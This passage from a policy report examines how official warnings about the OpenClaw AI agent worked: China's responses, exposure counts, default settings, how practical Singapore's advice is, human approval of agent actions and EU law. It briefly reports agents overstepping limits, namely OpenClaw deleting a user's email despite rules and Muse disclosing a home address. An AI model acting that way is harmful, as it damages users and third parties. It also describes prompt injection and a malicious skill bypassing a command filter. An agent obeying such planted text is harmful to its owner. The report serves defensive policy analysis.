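The February notice also took much of its content from private companies. Its practical recommendations came from Microsoft, and its news about malware that steals OpenClaw's configuration files came from the security firm Hudson Rock. ThaiCERT gave this information official standing and a local audience, but a user who followed security news could have learned it elsewhere.

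### China's subsidies, restrictions and paid removals

In early March, Chinese companies and local governments were encouraging people to use OpenClaw. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) cites press reports of mass installation events outside the Shenzhen headquarters of Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies. Local governments in Shenzhen and Wuxi were subsidising companies that built products on the agent. CNCERT noted in its alert that all the major Chinese cloud platforms offered one-click setup of OpenClaw.

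The national government then tried to curb enthusiasm for OpenClaw. Trivium China's *Beijing throws cold water on the OpenClaw frenzy* (2026) describes CNCERT as part of the cyberspace regulator, so its 10 March alert came from within a powerful agency. CyberDesserts, citing Bloomberg, reports that the next day the authorities restricted state-run companies and government agencies from installing OpenClaw on office devices. Bank employees had to declare existing copies for review by security staff. The restrictions also covered personal phones connected to company networks.

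These measures did not formally contradict the subsidies, which were for companies developing products. But a resident of Shenzhen might have taken the subsidies as a sign that officials thought the software was safe, which could have weakened the warning.

People were soon offering to remove OpenClaw for money. Cao and Jiang found in *China’s OpenClaw users paid to install viral AI agent* that "uninstall OpenClaw" was a trending search on Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, on a Thursday, apparently 12 March. A seller in Shanghai charged 299 yuan (about $44) and had made more than ten sales. Sellers in other large cities offered similar services.

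The two reporters describe social media as "flooded" with these offers, but the only sales they document are the Shanghai seller's. An offer is easy to post, and someone who had been installing OpenClaw for money would naturally try selling removals too. An expert quoted in the article said China had 40% of the world's OpenClaw systems. If China also had 40% of the three million users claimed in April, that would be 1.2 million people. Removing the agent for just 1% of them would have taken about 1,200 sellers with ten sales each.

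Paid removals are probably only a small part of all removals, because most people who can install a program can delete it for free. Those who paid for removal had probably also paid someone to install it. Some users wanted OpenClaw gone badly enough to pay, but that doesn't show how many others deleted it themselves.

The search term was trending two days after CNCERT's alert, which is consistent with the warning having caused the removals. The workplace restrictions fit the timing even better, as they had come out only one day before the term was trending. An employee who connected a personal phone to a bank's network now had a practical reason to remove the agent, whether or not they had read or agreed with the alert. Universities and security experts were also warning about OpenClaw that week. The Shanghai seller may have made some of those sales before 10 March.

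Cost and disappointment are the other likely explanations. OpenClaw is free, but its users usually pay for the language model behind it by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word. An agent working in the background can use a great many tokens. ClawBeat's *Why Everyone Stopped Talking About OpenClaw?* (2026), a summary of a blog post, attributes the later loss of interest partly to the resulting bills, along with security flaws, instability and competition from other agents.

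People probably paid for removals more because of security fears and workplace orders than because of high bills. Someone who finds the agent expensive or useless can switch it off or cancel the account with the model company for free. Paying 299 yuan makes more sense for someone who is afraid of what the program can still reach, or whose employer wants proof that it is gone. It is impossible to tell from one seller's record how much of the fear came from CNCERT's alert.

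Other Chinese users kept the agent running. On 31 March, three weeks after the alert, CyberDesserts searched Censys's data and found about 31,400 exposed servers on the clouds of Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, half the world total. Alibaba's cloud hosted about 12,000 of them, compared with at least 6,500 at the end of January. Developers and start-ups rented most of these servers, and the rules for state employers did not apply to them.

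CyberDesserts suggests that Chinese operators had seen less detailed security coverage than English speakers, but that is hard to reconcile with four official Chinese notices in less than two weeks. A simpler explanation is that one-click installation was still bringing in new users.

The cloud companies could settle much of this. They know when each customer created a server from the OpenClaw template and when the customer deleted it, so they could compare deletions before and after 10 March. They could also protect customers who never saw a warning by changing the template to close the control panel to the public internet. The guidelines of 22 March included recommendations for cloud companies. On 12 March, a research institute under the industry ministry also began work on standards for such agents, including user permissions and whether people can see what an agent is doing.

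### What the exposure counts can show

Most figures on OpenClaw's spread are counts of exposed instances. Companies such as Censys find these by contacting addresses across the internet and looking for replies that identify OpenClaw. Attackers can also see an instance that replies, but they cannot necessarily take it over. In January, Censys found that most of the instances it could reach required a secret token to use.

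Figures published within a few weeks of each other differ widely. SecurityScorecard's first count, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, was just over 40,000, while Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks estimated almost half a million in an interview reprinted by Claw Times. The July figure comes from Sabin (2026), *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*.

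| Date in 2026 | Count | Who counted | What they counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January | 2 | Censys | Control panels |
| 31 January | 21,639 | Censys | Panels titled "Moltbot" or "clawdbot" |
| About 9 February | 40,214 | SecurityScorecard | Instances, at 28,663 addresses |
| By 12 February | More than 135,000 | SecurityScorecard | Instances |
| Late March | Almost 500,000 | Maor, using Censys | Instances, method unclear |
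| 31 March | 63,070 | CyberDesserts, using Censys | Instances on four ports |
| 7 April | 85,478 | Censys | Control panels |
| July | More than 54,000 | Censys | Control panels |

The April and July figures are the easiest to compare because both come from Censys's annual report and count control panels. The count fell by about 37% between those months. The January figures are roughly comparable, although the 31 January search used the agent's two old names and could have missed panels that already used the new one.

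The blog CyberDesserts credits publicity and repeated warnings with a much earlier improvement. It calculates a 53% fall in six weeks by comparing SecurityScorecard's 135,000 instances in February with Censys's 63,070 on 31 March. But the two companies count differently. SecurityScorecard's first report listed 1.4 instances for every internet address. At that ratio, 135,000 instances would have been at about 96,000 addresses, and the fall would be about a third, even before allowing for other differences in method.

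SecurityScorecard's count also more than tripled within days, and Constantinescu describes the higher figure as a jump from counts reported the same day. Better detection probably explains more of this growth than new users do. In Censys's data, exposure nearly tripled between 31 January and 31 March, the period when CyberDesserts believes the warnings were working. It was higher still a week later.

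Maor's figure is also hard to accept. He said, based on a live search of Censys, that the count had doubled from 230,000 in a week, but Censys itself reported fewer than 90,000 panels soon afterwards. His search may have matched other software or counted the same server several times. AI Insight Log's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* gives the total on a public "watchboard" as 250,586, while fanweixiao's *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard* gives it as 605,904, of which 57% were in China. Neither figure has a clear date, so the increase between them cannot be compared with the timing of the warnings.

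Exposure grew to 85,478, but the warnings may still have worked, because it might have grown faster without them. Although growth had slowed since January, it would have slowed without the warnings too. If exposure had kept multiplying more than 21-fold every week, it would have passed four million by the day of the Dutch warning, more than the number of users OpenClaw claimed two months later.

The cause of the fall between April and July is also uncertain. Some owners probably followed the advice and closed their panels, while others probably lost interest in the agent, as usually happens after a craze, or stopped paying for a server. The number of servers exposing AI software of any kind rose by 63% between October 2025 and July 2026, so the fall was not part of a general decline. That makes a cause specific to OpenClaw more likely, but the cause could be fading interest in OpenClaw as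 well as the warnings.

Scans can detect a strong response to a security scare. Censys also tracked Cleo, a program businesses use to transfer files. Hinton (2026), in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers*, reports that in a typical month 1.9% of Cleo servers moved to a newer version. The rate jumped to 38.4% after the disclosure of a critical flaw in late 2024, and reached 63% after a second fix and reports of attacks. By contrast, users of Jenkins, a tool for software developers, upgraded at a steady 5% to 9% a month and responded little to new flaws.

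Researchers would need daily counts around 12 February and 10 March to tell whether OpenClaw's users behaved more like Cleo's or Jenkins's. The published counts were taken so far apart that exposure could have dipped for a week after either warning and recovered before the next count.

Even a perfect count would leave out most users. The 85,478 panels counted on 7 April equal less than 3% of the three million users OpenClaw claimed that month. The rest presumably ran the agent on a laptop or behind some protection, where a scanner could not find it. The counts are therefore a reasonable test of whether users followed the advice to keep the control panel off the public internet, but they cannot show whether anyone stopped installing skills from strangers or moved private files out of the agent's reach.

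An owner who closes the panel also drops out of the count but is still not safe. CyberDesserts points out that the agent keeps all its permissions and can still obey hidden instructions in a web page. The blog found databases running on thousands of the same machines but could not tell whether they held real data.

### Installs and active users

Much less is known about how many people installed OpenClaw or kept using it. The project claimed more than three million users in April, but there is no comparable figure from before or after, so the claim cannot show a trend. ClawBeat's *Peter Steinberger Almost Deleted OpenClaw. Then 4.7 Million People Downloaded It* (2026), published in late August, reports 4.7 million downloads in a single week.

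One person may download a program again for each update or new computer, and automated systems that build and test software may fetch it many times a day, so those two figures do not show that OpenClaw gained 4.7 million users in a week. But if the download figure is right, it suggests that many people and companies were still using OpenClaw months after the warnings.

By October, OpenClaw also had more than 390,000 stars on GitHub, where its developers publish the code. A star is a kind of bookmark that people rarely remove, so the total would keep rising even if most users had left.

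The best measure of how users responded would be the number of installations that check for updates each week. That number would fall as people deleted the agent, and the version numbers in the checks would show how many of the remaining installations had the latest security fixes. Some careful users block these checks, but that would matter less if their share stayed about the same from week to week.

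### Whether the defaults changed

A warning could have protected far more people by persuading OpenClaw's developers to ship safer settings. It is hard to tell whether one did, because sources disagree about what the default settings were. According to Censys, OpenClaw's control panel by default accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, and people who want to reach it from elsewhere should use an encrypted tunnel. CNCERT called the default configuration extremely fragile. Samer, in *40,000 OpenClaw Instances Exposed, And the Number Is Growing*, blames the exposure on a default that accepts connections from anywhere.

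Both accounts of the panel may be correct. Samer is referring to Docker, a tool that packages a program with everything it needs to run. Someone who installed OpenClaw directly on a laptop could have got the closed setting, while someone who used the Docker package on a rented server got the open one. That would also explain why tens of thousands of panels were visible without that many people deliberately opening them.

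OpenClaw 2.0 came out at the end of August, about 200 days after the Dutch warning. It changed installation, plugins and security, among other things, according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026). According to ClawBeat's October summary, version 2.0 and a separate edition for companies run the agent inside isolated containers and queue its actions for a person to approve. CNCERT had recommended containers in March, and Singapore had recommended human approval in May.

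The resemblance is not good evidence that officials influenced the developers. Microsoft had recommended isolation by February, and the makers of competing agents such as NanoClaw were already advertising safer designs. The team's stated aims were also different. Hannes Rudolph, the project's community manager, wrote in a blog post that the team had set out to simplify installation and rebuild the browser app, according to TechSpot's *OpenClaw 2.0 lands with an easier setup and a rebuilt browser app* (2026). Easier installation may bring in less technical users, which makes the default settings matter more.

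Because OpenClaw is open source, anyone can check when its defaults changed. A researcher could install every release from January to September on a clean computer, once directly and once with Docker, and record whether the panel is open to the internet, whether the agent runs in isolation and which actions need approval. Any protection in place before 12 February cannot be a response to the official warnings discussed here. For protections added later, the developers' public discussions might show whether they were responding to an official warning, a security company's report or a user's complaint.

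## How well advisories suit AI agents

Most people who run an AI agent will probably miss an official warning, as most parents who owned a talking doll did, because they have no more reason to visit a regulator's website. Agents differ more from earlier products in how hard a warning is to follow. A Zoom host could set a password in a minute and lose nothing, but the owner of an agent often has to give up some of what makes it useful.

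### How agents differ from earlier products

OpenClaw changes far faster than a router or a doll. In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026), Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu counted 470 security notices about it between 31 January and 15 April, more than six a day. Each notice covered a particular technical flaw, and a consumer advisory based on any one of them would soon have been out of date. The default settings changed too. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) explains that from about the start of April, OpenClaw ran commands in a sandbox, a sealed-off area of the computer, unless the owner had configured it differently or lacked the necessary software. This pace of change is a reason for advisories to rely less on detailed instructions and more on telling people to install updates.

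Unlike a phishing email, a prompt injection is usually invisible to the agent's owner, because an attacker can hide the instructions in a web page's code. Someone whose agent leaks a password may never connect the theft with the page. This strengthens the case for a warning, because people are unlikely to discover the danger themselves, whereas most crypto owners already knew they could lose money. But a useful warning has to be about the access people give the agent beforehand, since telling them to watch out for suspicious messages is poor advice when they usually cannot see those messages.

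Some of the harm falls on other people, such as the friends and clients whose messages are in the owner's inbox. As with infected cameras, owners therefore have less reason to act on a warning. This strengthens the case for warning employers as well, because they could lose their own data and can block the software.

The benefit of an agent also grows with its access, and this difference weakens the case for advisories more than any of the others. Suppose an agent saves its owner three hours a week if it can read email, and half an hour if it can't. An owner who withdraws the access loses 130 hours a year, worth $1,885 at the hourly rate Herley used. If doing so removes a 1% yearly risk, the possible loss has to exceed $188,500 before the advice is worth following, compared with $242 in the earlier example of a ten-minute change of settings. The hours are invented, but they show why someone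 might read, understand and believe a warning about access and still sensibly ignore it.

Finally, copies of OpenClaw keep appearing, and their users may not realise that a warning about OpenClaw concerns them. By May the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore was naming two variants, NanoClaw and Nvidia's NemoClaw. Zheng and colleagues cite a security test of six related agents, including KimiClaw and QClaw, which found significant weaknesses in all of them. An agency could warn about "any agent that can read your email" instead of naming products, but the more products a warning covers, the more it resembles the general crypto warnings that had little visible effect. Copies that run on a company's servers have one advantage for regulators, because the company can change the settings for all its customers.

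### Can people follow Singapore's advice?

*A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web* (Redmiles, Warford and colleagues, 2020) measured how practical security advice is. The researchers collected 374 pieces of advice and recruited 1,586 Americans to judge the advice and the web pages it came from. Participants rated how confident they were that they could carry out each piece of advice, and how time-consuming, disruptive and difficult it would be. Security professionals judged whether the advice would work. People were more likely to say they followed advice that scored well on the four practicality ratings.

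The table applies similar questions to the six recommendations that Singapore gave individuals, and adds a question about whether the owner can tell that a step worked. The answers are judgements, since nobody has surveyed users about these recommendations.

| Recommendation | Skill needed | Can the owner tell it worked? | Usefulness lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the agent off devices with sensitive data | Little, but it takes a second device | Mostly, unless accounts on the new device bring the data back | High for people who want help with their own files |
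| Run it from an account with few privileges | Moderate, more if the agent is already installed | Yes, by checking the account type | Low for most everyday tasks |
| Keep passwords, finances and personal details out of its reach | High, because the owner must know what each connection exposes | Rarely | Very high, since it rules out most work with email or bills |
| Install skills only from trusted sources | High, because the owner must judge a stranger's work | No, as a malicious skill can appear to work normally | Low to moderate |
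| Have a person approve risky actions | Moderate to set up, then careful reading every time | Partly | Moderate, because the agent has to wait |
| Update promptly and change access keys | Low for updates, moderate for keys | Yes | Low, though an update can break something |

The advice that protects people best is among the hardest to follow. Redmiles's participants rated three similar suggestions among the least practical: banking on a separate computer, using different computers for work and home, and keeping a computer off every network. Each received the worst possible rating on at least one of the four measures. The professionals thought all three would work and estimated that a separate banking computer would cut risk by about a third. Only three people rated each suggestion, so the individual scores are rough.

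Singapore's third recommendation, to keep sensitive data out of the agent's reach, is difficult to follow for a different reason. *A Close Look at a Systematic Method* (Barrera, Bellman and van Oorschot, 2022) examines a way of sorting security advice into practices, policies, principles and outcomes. This recommendation is an outcome, so the owner has to work out the steps. Anyone who connects the agent to email has already broken the rule, because an ordinary inbox contains invoices, medical letters and password-reset links.

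Some readers may also not understand the wording. Singapore advises individuals to check a skill's "verifiable provenance" and to rotate "API keys, OAuth tokens and other credentials", which are codes that let the agent use other services. *Quality and Inequity in Digital Security Education* (Redmiles, 2019) tested how well the American public understood online security advice by removing words from each document and asking people to fill the gaps. The average score was 47.9%, which counts as low comprehension, and documents on network security averaged 41.2%. Yet readers rated only about 13% of the documents as hard to read. Some people may therefore think they have followed an advisory when they have misunderstood it.

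Singapore was right to keep its list to six items. Redmiles and colleagues found 205 separate pieces of advice from the US government alone, and their 41 professionals placed 118 different suggestions among the top five things people should do. However, Singapore did not rank its six, so a reader with little time has to guess where to begin. Installing updates is the obvious choice because it takes little skill, barely reduces the agent's usefulness and can be confirmed by checking the version number, though it does not remove the danger of prompt injection.

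Zheng and colleagues advise owners to pay for the language model with prepaid credit, so that the service stops when the money runs out. Singapore's list doesn't include this advice, but almost anyone can follow it and see that it has worked. It protects people from a huge bill, though not from theft.

### Do people read what an agent asks them?

Singapore's fifth recommendation, human approval of risky actions, depends on people noticing when a request is dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research company hired 1,053 professional testers to use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a practice environment. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or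 more requests. An automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

People did much better in an experiment that used plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise an imaginary agent for a day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked, such as reading private messages or buying access to an airport lounge. People who decided whether to approve each action separately blocked about 60% of those seven.

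The two studies tested people under different conditions, so the gap between 13.6% and 60% does not mean that ordinary people are better judges than professionals. Yan's participants read short descriptions such as "add $12 travel insurance", and more than a third of the requests should have been refused. Anthropic's testers had to spot one bad command among many routine ones while trying to finish a coding task, which is closer to how people use an agent. Neither study involved real stakes. Anthropic was also defending its decision to replace manual approval with its own checker.

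Other evidence suggests that user approval often fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links user review to 105 of 290 incident reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval request showed a command but did not make clear how it would affect the user's files. Even developers have trouble seeing what an agent is doing. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Participants understood the changes they could review but were less sure how an agent used data in the background.

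Setting rules in advance made things worse in Yan's experiment. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions when the requests appeared. Overall they blocked only 97 of 245 unwanted actions, or 40%. Yan recruited some of this group later than the others, so the comparison is not fully randomized.

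The few "never" rules stopped everything they covered. An advisory could therefore improve on a general recommendation of human approval by telling people to forbid one or two things they never want an agent to do, such as reading bank records, and to require approval only for rare actions that they cannot undo. A flat ban on spending or deleting would suit fewer users because it would also block some tasks people want.

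### Warnings during installation and inside the agent

A warning in the installer would reach people who never visit an official website, and it would reach them before they have built routines around the agent. In the PDF experiment described earlier, a warning at start-up made many more people quit, though people who seek out a famous agent may be harder to deter.

The installer could also ask people to choose which folders and accounts the agent may use, with none selected at first. According to a government case study quoted in Singapore's advisory, accepting the risks of wider access "should be an intentional decision", and starting with nothing selected would require people to make that decision. Another warning could appear whenever the owner connects something new, because many people will add email or banking weeks after installation. These warnings would be rare enough that people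 might keep reading them.

The developer has to agree to include such a screen, and anyone who copies open-source code can remove it. Some of the people who most need the screen would also not see it. People in China who paid a stranger to install OpenClaw may never have seen an installer, and a cloud company's one-click setup can skip the choices.

Zheng and colleagues put the guidance into the agent through a skill called Aegis4All, which checks the agent's settings when the owner types "safe check". The skill gives a score out of 100, explains how to fix each problem and can have the agent make some of the changes. The score rose from 58 to 76 on a Linux computer and from 62.5 to 76.5 on a Windows computer.

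The Windows computer reached that score while still running the agent from an administrator's account, which goes against one of Singapore's main recommendations. The skill's instructions forbid the agent from fixing this itself, because moving to a new account would shut it down partway through, so the owner has to do it by hand. The score measures how closely the settings match the researchers' own checklist, not how many attacks the agent would resist.

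Ten people without a technical background then tried the skill. All of them ran the check and fixed at least one problem, and six completed all the fixes. Understanding the instructions was the main obstacle. Six of the seven people who broadly understood them finished, but none of the three who found them confusing did. Confidence in changing the settings stayed low, rising from 2.4 to 2.9 out of 5. Everyone received the skill, so the test cannot show whether it works better than a written list.

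Unlike an official web page, a skill can check the owner's settings, leave out advice that does not apply, and report whether a change worked. But people who install it have to trust an add-on from a stranger, which is what the advisories warn against, and a criminal could publish an imitation. The skill also adds 146 lines of rules to the agent's instructions, and a model can fail to follow such rules, as Summer Yue found when OpenClaw deleted her email. Singapore tells organisations to enforce approval through the system as well as through written instructions, and the same reasoning applies at home.

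A cybersecurity agency could publish a signed checker of its own, preferably as a separate program that works even if someone has tampered with the agent. The agency would have to maintain the checker for as long as people relied on it. With six new security notices a day, that would be far more work than writing an advisory.

### Who else could act on a warning?

Cloud hosts could make their setup templates safer, and registries such as ClawHub could remove dangerous skills. But registries first have to identify those skills. Zheng and colleagues cite an analysis that used three tools to scan 67,453 skill submissions. More than 80% of the skills flagged as malicious were flagged by only one tool, and all three tools agreed on just 0.69%. A registry would probably delete many harmless skills if it removed everything that any tool flagged, but it would remove almost nothing if it waited for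 all three to agree.

Mistakes by a registry are serious because OpenClaw treats an installed skill as a trusted source of instructions. Suwansathit and colleagues describe a malicious skill that worked through the text the model read and so bypassed OpenClaw's command filter. A registry that kept download records could at least notify everyone who had installed a skill before it was removed. These notices would resemble the internet providers' emails in the Mirai studies.

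App stores have much less control over OpenClaw than they had over DeepSeek in South Korea, because people can download the agent directly from its developers. Messaging services may matter more, because OpenClaw's owners often give it orders through chat apps, and it supports 15 messaging platforms. Those services could limit what automated accounts do, or they could tell contacts that a program is reading their messages.

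Model suppliers can reduce the risk of prompt injection in ways that owners cannot. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 hidden attacks ten times each on coding agents in July 2026. None succeeded against three Claude models with Anthropic's automatic checks turned on. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.8% of attempts succeeded with OpenAI's equivalent checks and 19% with unrestricted access. Anthropic had an interest in the result, and attackers will keep inventing new methods. Still, the results suggest that an owner's choice of model and safeguards can greatly affect the risk, which no one could learn from Singapore's list. A regulator could run such tests itself and publish the results.

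A model supplier could also cut off an unsafe agent, as OpenAI did with the maker of the talking bear. But OpenClaw users can switch to another company's model or run one on their own computer, so a cutoff would mostly inconvenience them unless several suppliers acted together.

Employers can follow advice that most households can't. OpenAI, for example, runs agents like OpenClaw internally with sandboxes, automatic review, a separate identity for each agent and activity monitoring. The longer list in Singapore's advisory includes similar measures for organisations. A family with one laptop can copy very little of this, so the same advisory may protect workplaces but give households almost no protection.

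### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is turning some of this advice into legal duties for manufacturers in stages. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had to alert the authorities within 24 hours and send details within 72. It must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Manufacturers have similar duties for severe security incidents.

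The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. If it fails to do so in time, the national response team may inform them. The manufacturer's warning should reach more people than a notice on a regulator's website, because the manufacturer may have its customers' email addresses or can put a message in the product. The requirement covers only flaws that attackers are already using, which are probably a small share of OpenClaw's 470.

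The main duties begin on 11 December 2027. Products sold from then on must have no known exploitable flaws and must come with secure default settings. Manufacturers must provide security updates, normally for at least five years, and the updates should install automatically where appropriate. Authorities will be able to order a company to fix, withdraw or recall a product, and fines for breaking the main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Products already on the market are exempt from these requirements unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them. An agent that gains new abilities every few weeks would probably lose that exemption quickly.

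It is less clear how the law will apply to prompt injection, which has no complete fix. Authorities could treat it as a known exploitable flaw, but they will more likely ask whether the manufacturer assessed the danger and limited it, for example by restricting what an agent can do after reading a stranger's message.

The law treats free software more lightly. Volunteers who publish code without commercial activity have no duties as manufacturers. A foundation or other organisation that supports free software intended for commercial use counts as a "steward". It must have a security policy and cooperate with authorities, but it cannot be fined. A company that builds a commercial product from the same code has the full duties of a manufacturer. The law could therefore bind the seller of a paid version of OpenClaw while leaving someone who copies the free code at home with little more than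 advice.

Until the end of 2027, a European regulator that wants to do more than warn has to use other laws. Data protection authorities can order a company to stop processing personal data, as Italy's did with DeepSeek. Such an order is harder to use against an agent that runs on its owner's computer, because the developers may never handle the data and the GDPR does not cover purely personal use. This may be one reason the Dutch authority warned about OpenClaw. The authority could still order an employer to stop using the agent on customers' records, or investigate the company whose model receives the data.

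Skill registries are a more promising target for legal action. The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies that host other people's material to let users report illegal content, and a host that ignores a well-founded report can become liable. A skill that steals passwords would very probably count as illegal content. Reporting removes one bad skill at a time, but it can begin years before the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act take effect.

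### When a large company supplies the agent

Many people will get an agent from a company they already use. OpenAI launched its always-on agents, called dots, on 29 September 2026. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes giving each agent its own computer, letting users set rules and running a separate check before the agent acts. These features cover part of Singapore's advice without requiring technical work from the user. For instance, the agent does not run on the user's own device, although it can still reach any accounts the user connects.

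A large supplier can also change a default for everyone. In August, Anthropic made its automatic checker the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. Customers who had never heard of approval fatigue got the new protection, while those who had already chosen another setting could keep that setting. No advisory about OpenClaw could have changed behaviour so widely in a day. Regulators can put pressure on a company that is able to make such changes.

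Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert quoted in CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, would like an agent to handle his paperwork but does not trust dots or Meta's agent, Muse, with his email or bank details. He thinks the companies released these products without enough security. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) cites a report that Muse gave out a user's home address without permission, which sent a buyer to his house. A separate computer does not prevent that kind of mistake, because the agent already had the address and a way to send it.

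The most useful advisory about an AI agent would contain facts that the supplier has not published, such as how often the agent shares private information in an independent test. Most of what users can now read about an agent's safeguards comes from the company that sells it. A regulator with test results could tell people which accounts not to connect to the agent, and could ask the supplier to fix any faults the test found. If the supplier refused, the regulator would know which company to order to fix them and could use the same results as evidence.
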